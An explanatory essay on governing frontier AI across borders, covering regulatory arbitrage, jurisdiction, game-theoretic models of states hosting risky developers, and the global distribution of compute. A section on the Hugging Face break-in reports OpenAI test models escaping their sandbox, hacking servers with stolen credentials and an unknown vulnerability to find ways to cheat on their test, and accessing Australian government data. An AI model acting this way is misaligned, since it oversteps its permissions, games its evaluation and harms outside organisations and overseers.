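# Governing AI development across borders: relocation, international waters and the limits of the United Nations

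## What makes AI development hard to govern across borders?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions that governments and companies use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is national. A parliament passes a law, a regulator applies it, and courts in the same country settle disputes. AI development is much less confined to one country. A company can employ its engineers in one country, train a model on computers in another and sell access to it almost everywhere. If the model causes harm, the victims may live in a country whose government had no say in those decisions.

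The problem matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science on these models, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It lists cross-border harm among the main obstacles to managing the risks, but makes no policy recommendations.

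### How a frontier model comes about

In the first and largest stage of training a frontier model, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, each time the model makes a mistake. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with further training, which takes less computing power (compute) and more human labour. The finished model is stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it.

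The developer then deploys the model by connecting it to an interface, filters and tools, and putting the resulting system to use, either inside the company or with customers. Most customers of the leading companies never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer controls, and get answers back. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

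A regulator can step in at several points along this chain. It can limit who may buy advanced chips, using export controls when the buyers are foreign. It can impose duties on any training run that uses more than a certain amount of compute. It can require a developer to guard the weights against theft, or forbid the developer to publish them. Or it can require safety tests before the developer may sell the model. How much the first two methods achieve depends on how much compute a dangerous model takes. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now get better results by letting a model use more compute while it answers, so the size of the training run has become a less reliable guide to what the model can do.

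A rule on sales also applies only after a model exists, and by then its developer may have been using it internally for months. Outsiders know little about these internal systems, which can be more capable than anything available to the public.

### Four things that can move

An AI company's legal seat, staff, training runs and finished weights can each be in a different place, even though people speak of the company as being "in" one country.

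In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023), a security scholar at the University at Albany, imagined a firm that wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with false content from a text model without safeguards. The law at home forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Nussbaum borrowed the pattern from money laundering. He conceded that the most effective systems of the time belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, but his example shows how many separate activities a single rule would have to cover.

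An AI company can avoid rules that depend on where it is registered by moving its legal seat. If a country requires every AI company registered there to submit its models for testing, a company's owners can set up a new parent company in Bermuda and transfer the business to it on paper. The requirement then no longer applies, even though the engineers and computers have not moved.

The country could instead license people and forbid any resident to work on an untested model. This would cover resident engineers no matter who employs them, but not colleagues the company hires abroad, who can log in to the same computers and finish the work.

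If a country required permits for large training runs, the requirement would apply only to computers in that country. A company could avoid it by renting a data centre abroad, without moving its headquarters or staff.

Weights are the hardest of the four to contain. Even if the country forbids developers to publish them, residents can download a comparable model published abroad, and nobody can undo that release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user will have kept a copy or will find another. At the start of 2026, they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Theft would have the same effect as publication. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand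 the best-equipped attackers. Some capability can spread without the weights moving, because a developer can train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

Some parts of an AI developer's operation are easier to move than others. Changing its legal seat takes paperwork, and copying model weights takes a file transfer. Engineers are harder to move because they have families and visas, and a large data centre needs land, electricity and a supply of chips. Regulators therefore have reason to attach their rules to whatever is hardest to move. Evidence is still needed to establish whether developers actually leave.

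### Jurisdiction and regulatory arbitrage

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over a person, company or event, and lawyers divide it into three parts. A state can make rules, its courts can judge whether someone broke them, and its officials can enforce them by searching premises, seizing property or making arrests.

States regularly make rules about conduct abroad that causes damage at home, and their courts sometimes hear cases against foreign companies, but enforcement is much more tightly bound to territory. Police may not enter a data centre in another country without that country's consent. A government with a valid law and a favourable judgment may therefore be unable to enforce either unless the company has an office, money or customers within its reach.

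That gap makes regulatory arbitrage possible, which Bengio and colleagues define as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules. Since a firm can relocate only part of its work, it is more useful to define the term slightly more widely, as placing an activity where the rules are laxer to avoid stricter ones elsewhere. Tshilidzi Marwala warns in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, March 2026) that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one country may continue their work in another, though he names no developer that has done so. He thinks a single global regulator is unlikely because states regard AI as too important to give up control of it. He proposes that they recognise one another's safety standards instead.

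Common rules would reduce arbitrage, but they also have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues mention long negotiations, less room for countries to try different approaches, and a loss of national sovereignty. These drawbacks are easier to justify if the harm is serious and crosses borders.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI, based in San Francisco, disclosed that its own models were behind an intrusion at Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and data (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and placed them in a sandbox, a testing environment that is supposed to be cut off from outside systems. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the models found a way onto the internet.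 They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers, looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion a week before the disclosure, but learned who was responsible only when OpenAI identified itself.

One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. The other was more capable and still in internal testing. The harm came from the development process, and a law that begins to apply when a company sells a product would not have covered the second model.

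Both companies were American, so one country's courts and police had authority over everyone involved. No single country had that authority in other incidents that came to light later. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model entered Australian government websites and obtained non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the access took place on June 18, that OpenAI learned of it in August, and that the company told the government on September 10 in an email to a publicly listed address. OpenAI said the model had not accessed personal health records.

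Australia's power differs across the three parts of jurisdiction. It can make rules about access to its own government's computers, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government is considering whether the Medicare breach broke existing law. Enforcing such a law would be harder, because the model, the records and the people who ran the test are all across the Pacific. When a parliamentary committee held a hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised and said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI, which had caused it, wrote to the agency, and Kwon agreed that it might otherwise never have come to light.

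The incidents extended beyond Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cases in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) did things nobody intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's technical account, that OpenAI had missed several early signs of its models breaking out of their test environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) describes how an independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, later found that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts as early as May. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it asked them to examine only the events of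 July 7 to 13.

### How serious is the danger?

After the break-in, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that talk of a "rogue" AI takes pressure off the company, since people had decided to switch off the safeguards and instructed the models to look for complex ways to attack. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the break-in showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation. These views are compatible, because Cools is talking about responsibility rather than autonomy. If he is right, there are identifiable people a law could apply to.

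Researchers disagree more deeply about whether AI systems could one day escape human control altogether, with outcomes as bad as human extinction. According to Bengio and colleagues, those who consider this implausible argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues themselves judged in February 2026 that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible. They use "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The July break-in doesn't meet that definition, because the two companies contained it.

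The case for international control depends largely on this dispute. If the worst harm from a laboratory escape is a break-in, then a duty to report, ordinary criminal law and compensation may be enough, even if they work slowly across borders. If the worst harm is irreversible, later remedies are worth very little, and governments would need some say over development in other countries before the harm occurs.

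### A firm, a small state and a great power

Warnings that AI development will simply go elsewhere tend to confuse the worry that companies will leave with the worry that a rival country will get ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of such warnings, reports that OpenAI has argued both that regulatory arbitrage will push development towards places with minimal oversight and that even modest compliance duties could "undermine our national security" by slowing progress. If every American developer promised to stay in California for good, the worry about China would be just as strong, and a treaty with China would not stop a company from renting a data centre in some third country.

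A firm that avoids rules wants to keep its business without the obligations. OpenAI told a British government consultation that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models". The natural remedy is to tie the obligation to something the firm can't take with it, usually its customers. A market-access rule does this by requiring any firm that wants to sell in a country to meet that country's requirements, wherever it trained its models. The rule is much weaker against a firm that doesn't want to sell there or that gives its model weights away.

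A small state that offers lax rules has a different motive, namely income. Nussbaum points to Panama and Liberia, which profit considerably from registering large ships whose owners want to escape costly rules on safety, tax and working conditions. Such a state may have no AI ambitions. Other governments could make the business less attractive by withholding chips or trade, or could pay the state to give it up. Either should be feasible with a country that buys its advanced chips abroad and depends on larger economies for much else.

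Neither approach is likely to work on a great power that refuses to limit its own developers, because it has a large home market and can answer trade pressure with its own. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that the United States produced nearly two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024 and China about a quarter. These two countries are rivals, and each may hesitate to accept safety measures that slow its own developers unless the other accepts comparable ones. Each would also want a way to check that the other was complying.

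## Why might every state tolerate a danger that all of them share?

A government that takes the dangers of AI seriously can still do best for its own citizens by allowing development, because it keeps the taxes and jobs that a developer brings while other countries bear part of any harm. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to identify when this happens and what would change it.

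### Ten states and a risky developer

In a simple example, ten states each have an offer from a different developer whose work could do damage around the world. A state gains 10 units by hosting its developer. Each hosted developer adds 60 units of damage, split evenly among the ten states, so each state loses 6.

A government that accepts the offer gains 10 and loses 6 because of its own developer, so accepting leaves it 4 better off than refusing. It also loses 6 for every other state that hosts, but it can't prevent that by refusing. Accepting is therefore better whatever the others do, and all ten accept. Each then gains 10 and loses 60, ending at −50, whereas each would have ended at 0 if all had refused.

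Each government in this example leaves out the 54 of damage that its developer does to the other nine, though none is careless or misinformed. The same problem arises with any developer whose total damage is more than 10, so that the world loses overall, but less than 100, so that the host's tenth of the damage is still smaller than its gain. Above 100, even a selfish government would refuse the developer.

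A penalty of more than 4 for hosting would make refusal the better choice for every government. Alternatively, the other nine states could pay a would-be host slightly more than 4 to refuse. Each would pay less than half a unit and save 6, but each would prefer the other eight to pay.

Some disasters can happen only once. If people permanently lost control of one AI system, the escape of a second might make little difference. Suppose, then, that the total damage is 150 whether one state hosts or many do, and that each state bears 15 of it. A state that hosts alone gains 10 but loses 15, so no government wants to be first. Once any state hosts, though, the others lose 15 whatever they do, and each can cut its net loss to 5 by hosting too.

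The table gives one state's result under both assumptions.

| Other states that host | Additive damage: refuse | Additive damage: host | One-off damage: refuse | One-off damage: host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | −6 | −2 | −15 | −5 |
| 9 | −54 | −50 | −15 | −5 |

With one-off damage, "nobody hosts" and "everybody hosts" are both stable, because in either case no state can do better by changing only its own choice. All ten states would prefer that nobody hosts, and they can maintain that outcome as long as each expects the others to refuse.

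One dissenting government is enough to upset this. Suppose it estimates its own share of the damage at 6 instead of 15, perhaps because it thinks the warnings are exaggerated. It then expects a net gain of 4 from hosting alone, so it accepts. The other nine still estimate their shares at 15, but they now do better by hosting too. A penalty just above 4 would have deterred the dissenter at the start, but once all ten host, it takes a penalty above 10 to make any of them stop.

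Real dangers probably lie somewhere between these two examples. Suppose each host has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a one-off catastrophe. A second host raises the overall chance from 5 to 9.75 percent, almost as much as the first host added, so the damage is close to additive. If each host's chance were 90 percent, a second would raise the overall chance only to 99 percent. A treaty that covers nine of the ten states therefore prevents most of the harm if damage is additive, but almost none if any single host is nearly certain to cause the catastrophe.

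### Prisoners, assurance and weakest links

The example with additive damage is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has one choice that is best for it whatever the others do, but all are worse off when everyone makes that choice than when no one does. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give a general condition, taken from work by the economist Scott Barrett. If a country gives up 1 by showing restraint and each of N countries gains b as a result, there is a dilemma whenever bN > 1 > b. In the ten-state example, a state that refuses gives up 10 and spares each state 6, so b is 0.6 and bN is 6, which meets the condition.

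One-off damage produces an assurance game instead, in which each state is willing to refuse to host if it is confident that the others will refuse too. Credible promises or mutual inspections might be enough to stop every state from hosting. They wouldn't be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that fully trusted the others to refuse would still gain by hosting.

The same difference appears in research on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Economists usually assume that the total supply is the sum of all contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) considers two other possibilities. Under a "weakest-link" rule, the total is only as large as the smallest contribution, just as a sea wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Under a "best-shot" rule, only the largest contribution counts. Safety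 from a one-off AI disaster follows the weakest-link rule, since nine strict states and one lax one are no safer than ten lax ones.

Hirshleifer's result is mildly encouraging. Members of a group undersupply a weakest-link good less than an ordinary public good, because anyone who holds back reduces the total for themselves too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory in experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. But their participants chose in sequence, whereas governments often have to decide without seeing what the others have done.

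Governments also don't know exactly how the others weigh the costs. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* analyses a weakest-link good when each participant knows only its own cost of contributing. It finds several possible equilibria, and even the best is inefficient. The nine cautious states are in a similar position if they can't tell which of them is the dissenter.

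A state can also be a weak link because it lacks the means to do its part. Barrett's book *Why cooperate?* has a chapter on weakest links, global public goods that depend on whichever states contribute least. Smallpox eradication, for example, required every country to eliminate the disease. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) explains that theory predicted no free riding, yet some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help, and money for that help was hard to find even though the worldwide benefits of eradication exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. A poor country that promised to keep out reckless AI developers might likewise need someone else to pay for its inspectors.

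### Why a treaty has to enforce itself

Within a country, the players in a prisoner's dilemma can sign a contract that a court will enforce. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), starts from the fact that no such court stands above states. A state need not join a treaty, and if it joins and then breaks its promise, nobody can reliably force it to comply. A treaty that requires states to act against their immediate interests must therefore be self-enforcing, which means its members must find it worthwhile to stay in and to carry out whatever threats hold the treaty together.

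This makes the penalty in the ten-state example harder to apply than it looks. If punishing a host hurts the other states more than it helps them, the host has no reason to believe they will do it. Barrett concludes that cooperation will usually be partial. He also argues that where a treaty depends on credible threats, payments between members add very little by themselves to what the members can achieve, because someone must then make the rich countries pay.

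If a treaty's members restrict trade with non-members, a state loses more by staying out as the treaty grows. Above a certain size, each remaining state prefers to join. Barrett notes that joining then becomes a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what the others do, although the underlying problem is still a prisoner's dilemma.

The number of countries involved also matters. Barrett finds regional problems easier to solve, partly because they involve fewer countries and partly because neighbours deal with each other often enough to repay help and harm. Efforts to govern frontier AI have some of this advantage as long as a few countries do most of the work, but would lose it if the work became cheap enough for dozens of countries to host.

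### How competition wears down precautions

In the ten-state example every developer is equally dangerous, but real developers decide how careful to be, and competition can affect that decision. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this.

In this model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who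 wins, and a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. On the other hand, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that event it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

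s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the safety level, and μ measures how much skill matters in the race relative to corner-cutting. If μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers that chance to 20 percent. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because cutting corners then helps a team less.

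More surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. The two teams that were perfectly safe when neither knew any team's capability have a one in three chance of disaster if each knows its own, and about a 42 percent chance if each also knows the other's, according to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety.

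That result does not necessarily count against international inspections, because the information in the model concerns capability, whereas safety inspectors would be checking precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could agree to be safer than competition alone would make them. At most, the result implies that inspectors should try to confirm that a developer is complying without revealing how far it has progressed.

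The model assumes that one team wins everything and that only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, a team that is behind can also cause serious harm, so extra teams would be dangerous even if none of them cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety always slows a team down, which is less obvious for a company whose customers and investors may leave after an accident. Still, hostility is a part of the model that governments can influence. Joint projects, or simply more trust, would lower the risk without anyone having to give up the technology.

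### When regulators compete too

Governments can be drawn into a similar contest, called a race to the bottom. They lower their standards one after another to attract or keep an industry, until all have weaker rules than they wanted. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes how this might start and what could stop it.

They begin with a government that makes a rule for conduct within its territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers in the original country. Their example of such a move is Google Books. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allows "fair use", and Europeans could still use the service. If companies evade a rule this way, the government must either tolerate the evasion or extend the rule beyond its borders.

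When a company can choose among several governments, it can also influence a host country's rules by sharing some of its savings with that country. Lancieri and colleagues point to Ireland, which presented itself as a low-tax, low-regulation base within the European Union. As technology companies brought more well-paid jobs, Ireland had more reason to accommodate them, while other EU countries bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with their own incentives. In the ten-state example, a company can increase a host's gain until hosting becomes worthwhile.

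Lancieri and colleagues don't think this process has to reach the bottom. They consider evasion relatively rare, partly because firms know that governments can extend their laws abroad. They describe four possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends mainly on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose by adapting a product to each country.

| Outcome | How it comes about | Example | Effect on welfare |
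|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Governments tolerate some arbitrage, and adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection | Potentially high, since rules can match local preferences |
| International harmonisation | Differences become costly enough that governments bridge them | Competition policy, especially the review of mergers | Mostly positive if governments join freely and know what they are agreeing to |
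| Unilateral imposition, or the "Brussels effect" | Companies apply one large market's strict rule everywhere, and other governments don't object | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C sockets after an EU rule | Uncertain |
| Fragmentation, or "splinternet" | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the loss of scale | Content rules that led Google and Meta to withdraw services from some countries | Uncertain |

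Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments consider the technology too important to let others write the rules. Some countries may accept worse AI models at home if that helps them stay ahead of rivals. In a later summary, Lancieri and colleagues suggest that allied countries may align some of their rules. They also suggest that a January 2025 executive order, in which President Trump withdrew several earlier safety measures, may encourage companies to move to the United States, so a large country could also become a haven.

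Their scheme needs some adjustment for a danger that crosses borders. Multiple local regimes work well for consumer protection because a country with weak rules mainly hurts its own shoppers. But if its weak rules expose everyone to the same disaster, "tolerating some arbitrage" leaves all ten states hosting. Harmonisation may not be safe either. Lancieri and colleagues see a risk that companies will persuade governments to converge on rules that suit the industry, leaving every country with the same low standard.

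### Do strict rules hand the lead to rivals?

Governments that resist AI regulation often cite the worry that a rival country will get ahead. US Senator Ted Cruz, for example, has argued that America should beat China by innovating faster, without "European-style regulations".

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) that rules abroad are making leading Western firms divert engineers and capital into compliance. Meanwhile, it contends, China's state-backed companies carry no comparable burden at home and are expanding in the markets where American firms face the heaviest rules. If so, these rules would weaken the West's position relative to China as well as reduce company profits.

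Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this reasoning works only if a lead lasts, safety rules noticeably slow developers, and being first makes a country safer even though it took fewer precautions to get there.

Abiri doubts that a country's lead in AI would last. On Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper training, open publication and the movement of researchers between employers. His figures stop in early 2025, and users' preferences between chatbots are a poor guide to military or scientific ability. Even a short lead could matter if a country used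 it to do something decisive, as Abiri acknowledges in principle.

Abiri disputes the idea that AI in China is unregulated. Since 2023, binding rules there have required security assessments and content reviews for generative AI, and Baidu reportedly had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. He also argues that good regulation can speed things up. After reforms that began in 1992, the median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months. But much of this evidence comes from medicine, finance and the environment. It shows that rules need not be slow, though not that safety tests for frontier models would impose little burden.

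Abiri argues that hasty development spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons to adversaries, and in the longer run encourages countries to deploy systems they can't control. His opponents' best answer is that the adversary will develop those tools anyway. Rapid copying gives that answer some force. It prevents a country from keeping a lead by deregulating, but it also means that a country can't keep a dangerous capability from others just by being careful itself. Abiri's evidence is therefore a stronger argument for shared rules than for regulating alone.

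In the ten-state example, this dispute is about the size of the gain, which was set at 10. With additive damage, hosting is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 6. If the advantage of lax rules is small or soon disappears, the gain may fall below 6, and each state will refuse to host out of self-interest. If governments believe that the leading country will dominate the rest, they will estimate the gain at far more than 10, and a penalty of 4 won't deter them. A mistaken belief in a lasting lead would do as much damage as a correct one, because governments act on what they believe.

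### The price of common rules

Countries would learn less from one another under common rules. If ten countries test models in ten ways, they can compare the results and copy what works. If they all use one method, they learn only whether it was tolerable, and they may find it hard to abandon. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed. Common rules make this dilemma worse, because an early mistake would apply everywhere and correcting it might take another round of negotiations.

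Lancieri and colleagues consider harmonisation especially slow and difficult on subjects that involve national security or a society's values, and AI involves both. A treaty that defines dangerous models by their training compute could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

A rule can also suit some of the countries that adopt it much better than others. Even within one country, rules designed for the largest firms can heavily burden smaller ones. Abiri concedes that this happened with the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The act was aimed at risk-taking on Wall Street, but small banks bore a disproportionate share of compliance costs that exceeded $50 billion a year. A licensing system designed for American and Chinese laboratories could similarly burden a country with two small AI companies and few officials who can assess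 a model.

Letting every country set its own rules has similar drawbacks. An article in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that differences between countries' rules stifle innovation more than regulation itself does, and that small firms suffer most because only large ones can afford to operate everywhere. The United Nations University article on arbitrage also notes that the largest companies can pay for lawyers in dozens of countries, while start-ups often can't.

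Much of the loss comes from making common rules too broad. To prevent a disaster that one state could cause for all, states need a minimum standard for the most dangerous work, which each could exceed and test in its own way. They don't need to agree on copyright or chatbots for children. They would still have to agree on how high to set the standard, and the government that puts its own share of the damage at 6 will want it lower than the rest.

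## Can dangerous AI systems be built anywhere?

In the ten-state example, every state had a developer whose work could do damage around the world. If only the most advanced models are that dangerous, very few states have such a developer today, because training these models takes an enormous number of scarce chips. If the models of a year or two ago are dangerous enough, many more states have one or soon will, because the compute needed to reproduce a given capability falls quickly and some developers publish their models' weights.

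### Where the computers are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a higher combined share, with two countries controlling about 90 percent of the compute behind frontier systems. That share may be higher partly because American companies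 control many computers in other countries.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure that foreign control. They catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of the value was 56 percent. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than a third of the total value. Still, an American firm may well operate a data centre that a government pays for on its own soil.

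Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list because they rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier developers. A new developer would therefore not need to build its own data centre if one of the owners would rent it enough chips.

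The largest individual sites are also in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order is uncertain, since another Epoch AI page ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts, and the institute expects about one in five of its estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

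All this costs more than most governments could spend. The four largest American cloud and internet companies spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They conclude that small and middle powers can realistically run and adapt models themselves, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

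### Who makes the chips

Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that provide the large majority of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. Nvidia alone accounts for more than 60 percent, according to Stanford HAI, but it doesn't manufacture its own chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells commercially. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory and special packaging to join the parts, and supplies of both are tight.

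Huawei is the only designer on the list outside the United States, and its difficulties show how hard it is to replace this supply chain. American export controls keep the best foreign chips and machines from Chinese firms, so Huawei has to rely on older manufacturing technology. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together give it roughly a hundredfold advantage. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

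China has other ways to get compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI says American rules generally permit.

### Which states could host a frontier run today?

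Frontier training runs keep growing. The largest known runs of 2025 took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations), though developers now seldom publish such figures. The new sites allow much larger runs. A million H100-equivalents working for three months at a third of their peak speed would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as many.

Four sites give an idea of who could do this. Colossus 2 is the largest by computing power. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a site in southern Malaysia that became fully operational around October 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* covers one under construction in Abu Dhabi, whose first two buildings should be ready in December. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes the fourth, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. The last two columns of the table assume that each site does nothing else and runs at a third of its peak speed.

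| Site | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | 946 to 1,246 | 6 days | 2 months |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | 473 | 15 days | 5 months |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 253,000 | 200 | 5 weeks | 11 months |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 170 | 3.5 months | 3 years |

These times are optimistic because they leave out failed runs and the many experiments that come before a final run, and they assume low-precision arithmetic that doesn't suit every part of training. But they show that the Malaysian site is large enough for a run at or near the frontier. It now has nearly six times the 100,000 H100-equivalents that the world's largest site had in September 2024.

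China could certainly host a training run on the scale of 2025, but it would probably have to combine several sites for a run on the largest scale now possible in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese site at Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Horinger also needs about two and a half times as much electricity per unit of compute as the Malaysian site. Yet Chinese developers train models not far behind the best American ones, partly on foreign chips.

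Hosting a large data centre doesn't mean a state has a company that develops frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines twenty jurisdictions where, as of July 2026, no locally based company had trained a model that would count as a frontier model under California's AI law. Governments like these can influence how companies use models, but not how they create them. OpenAI will use the data centre in Abu Dhabi, and the chips there probably belong to the Emirati company G42, which needs American permission to import them. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips in Malaysia, but Nvidia designed them.

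Only the United States could quickly host the largest training runs without anyone's permission. China could host somewhat smaller ones, also without permission. Malaysia has the hardware, and the United Arab Emirates soon will, but either would need a foreign developer and a continuing supply of foreign chips.

More states could carry out a training run on the scale of those in 2025, which about 50,000 H100-equivalents would complete in six months. At the Malaysian site's construction cost of roughly $31,000 per H100-equivalent, that many would cost about $1.5 billion. Dozens of states could afford this if someone would sell them the chips.

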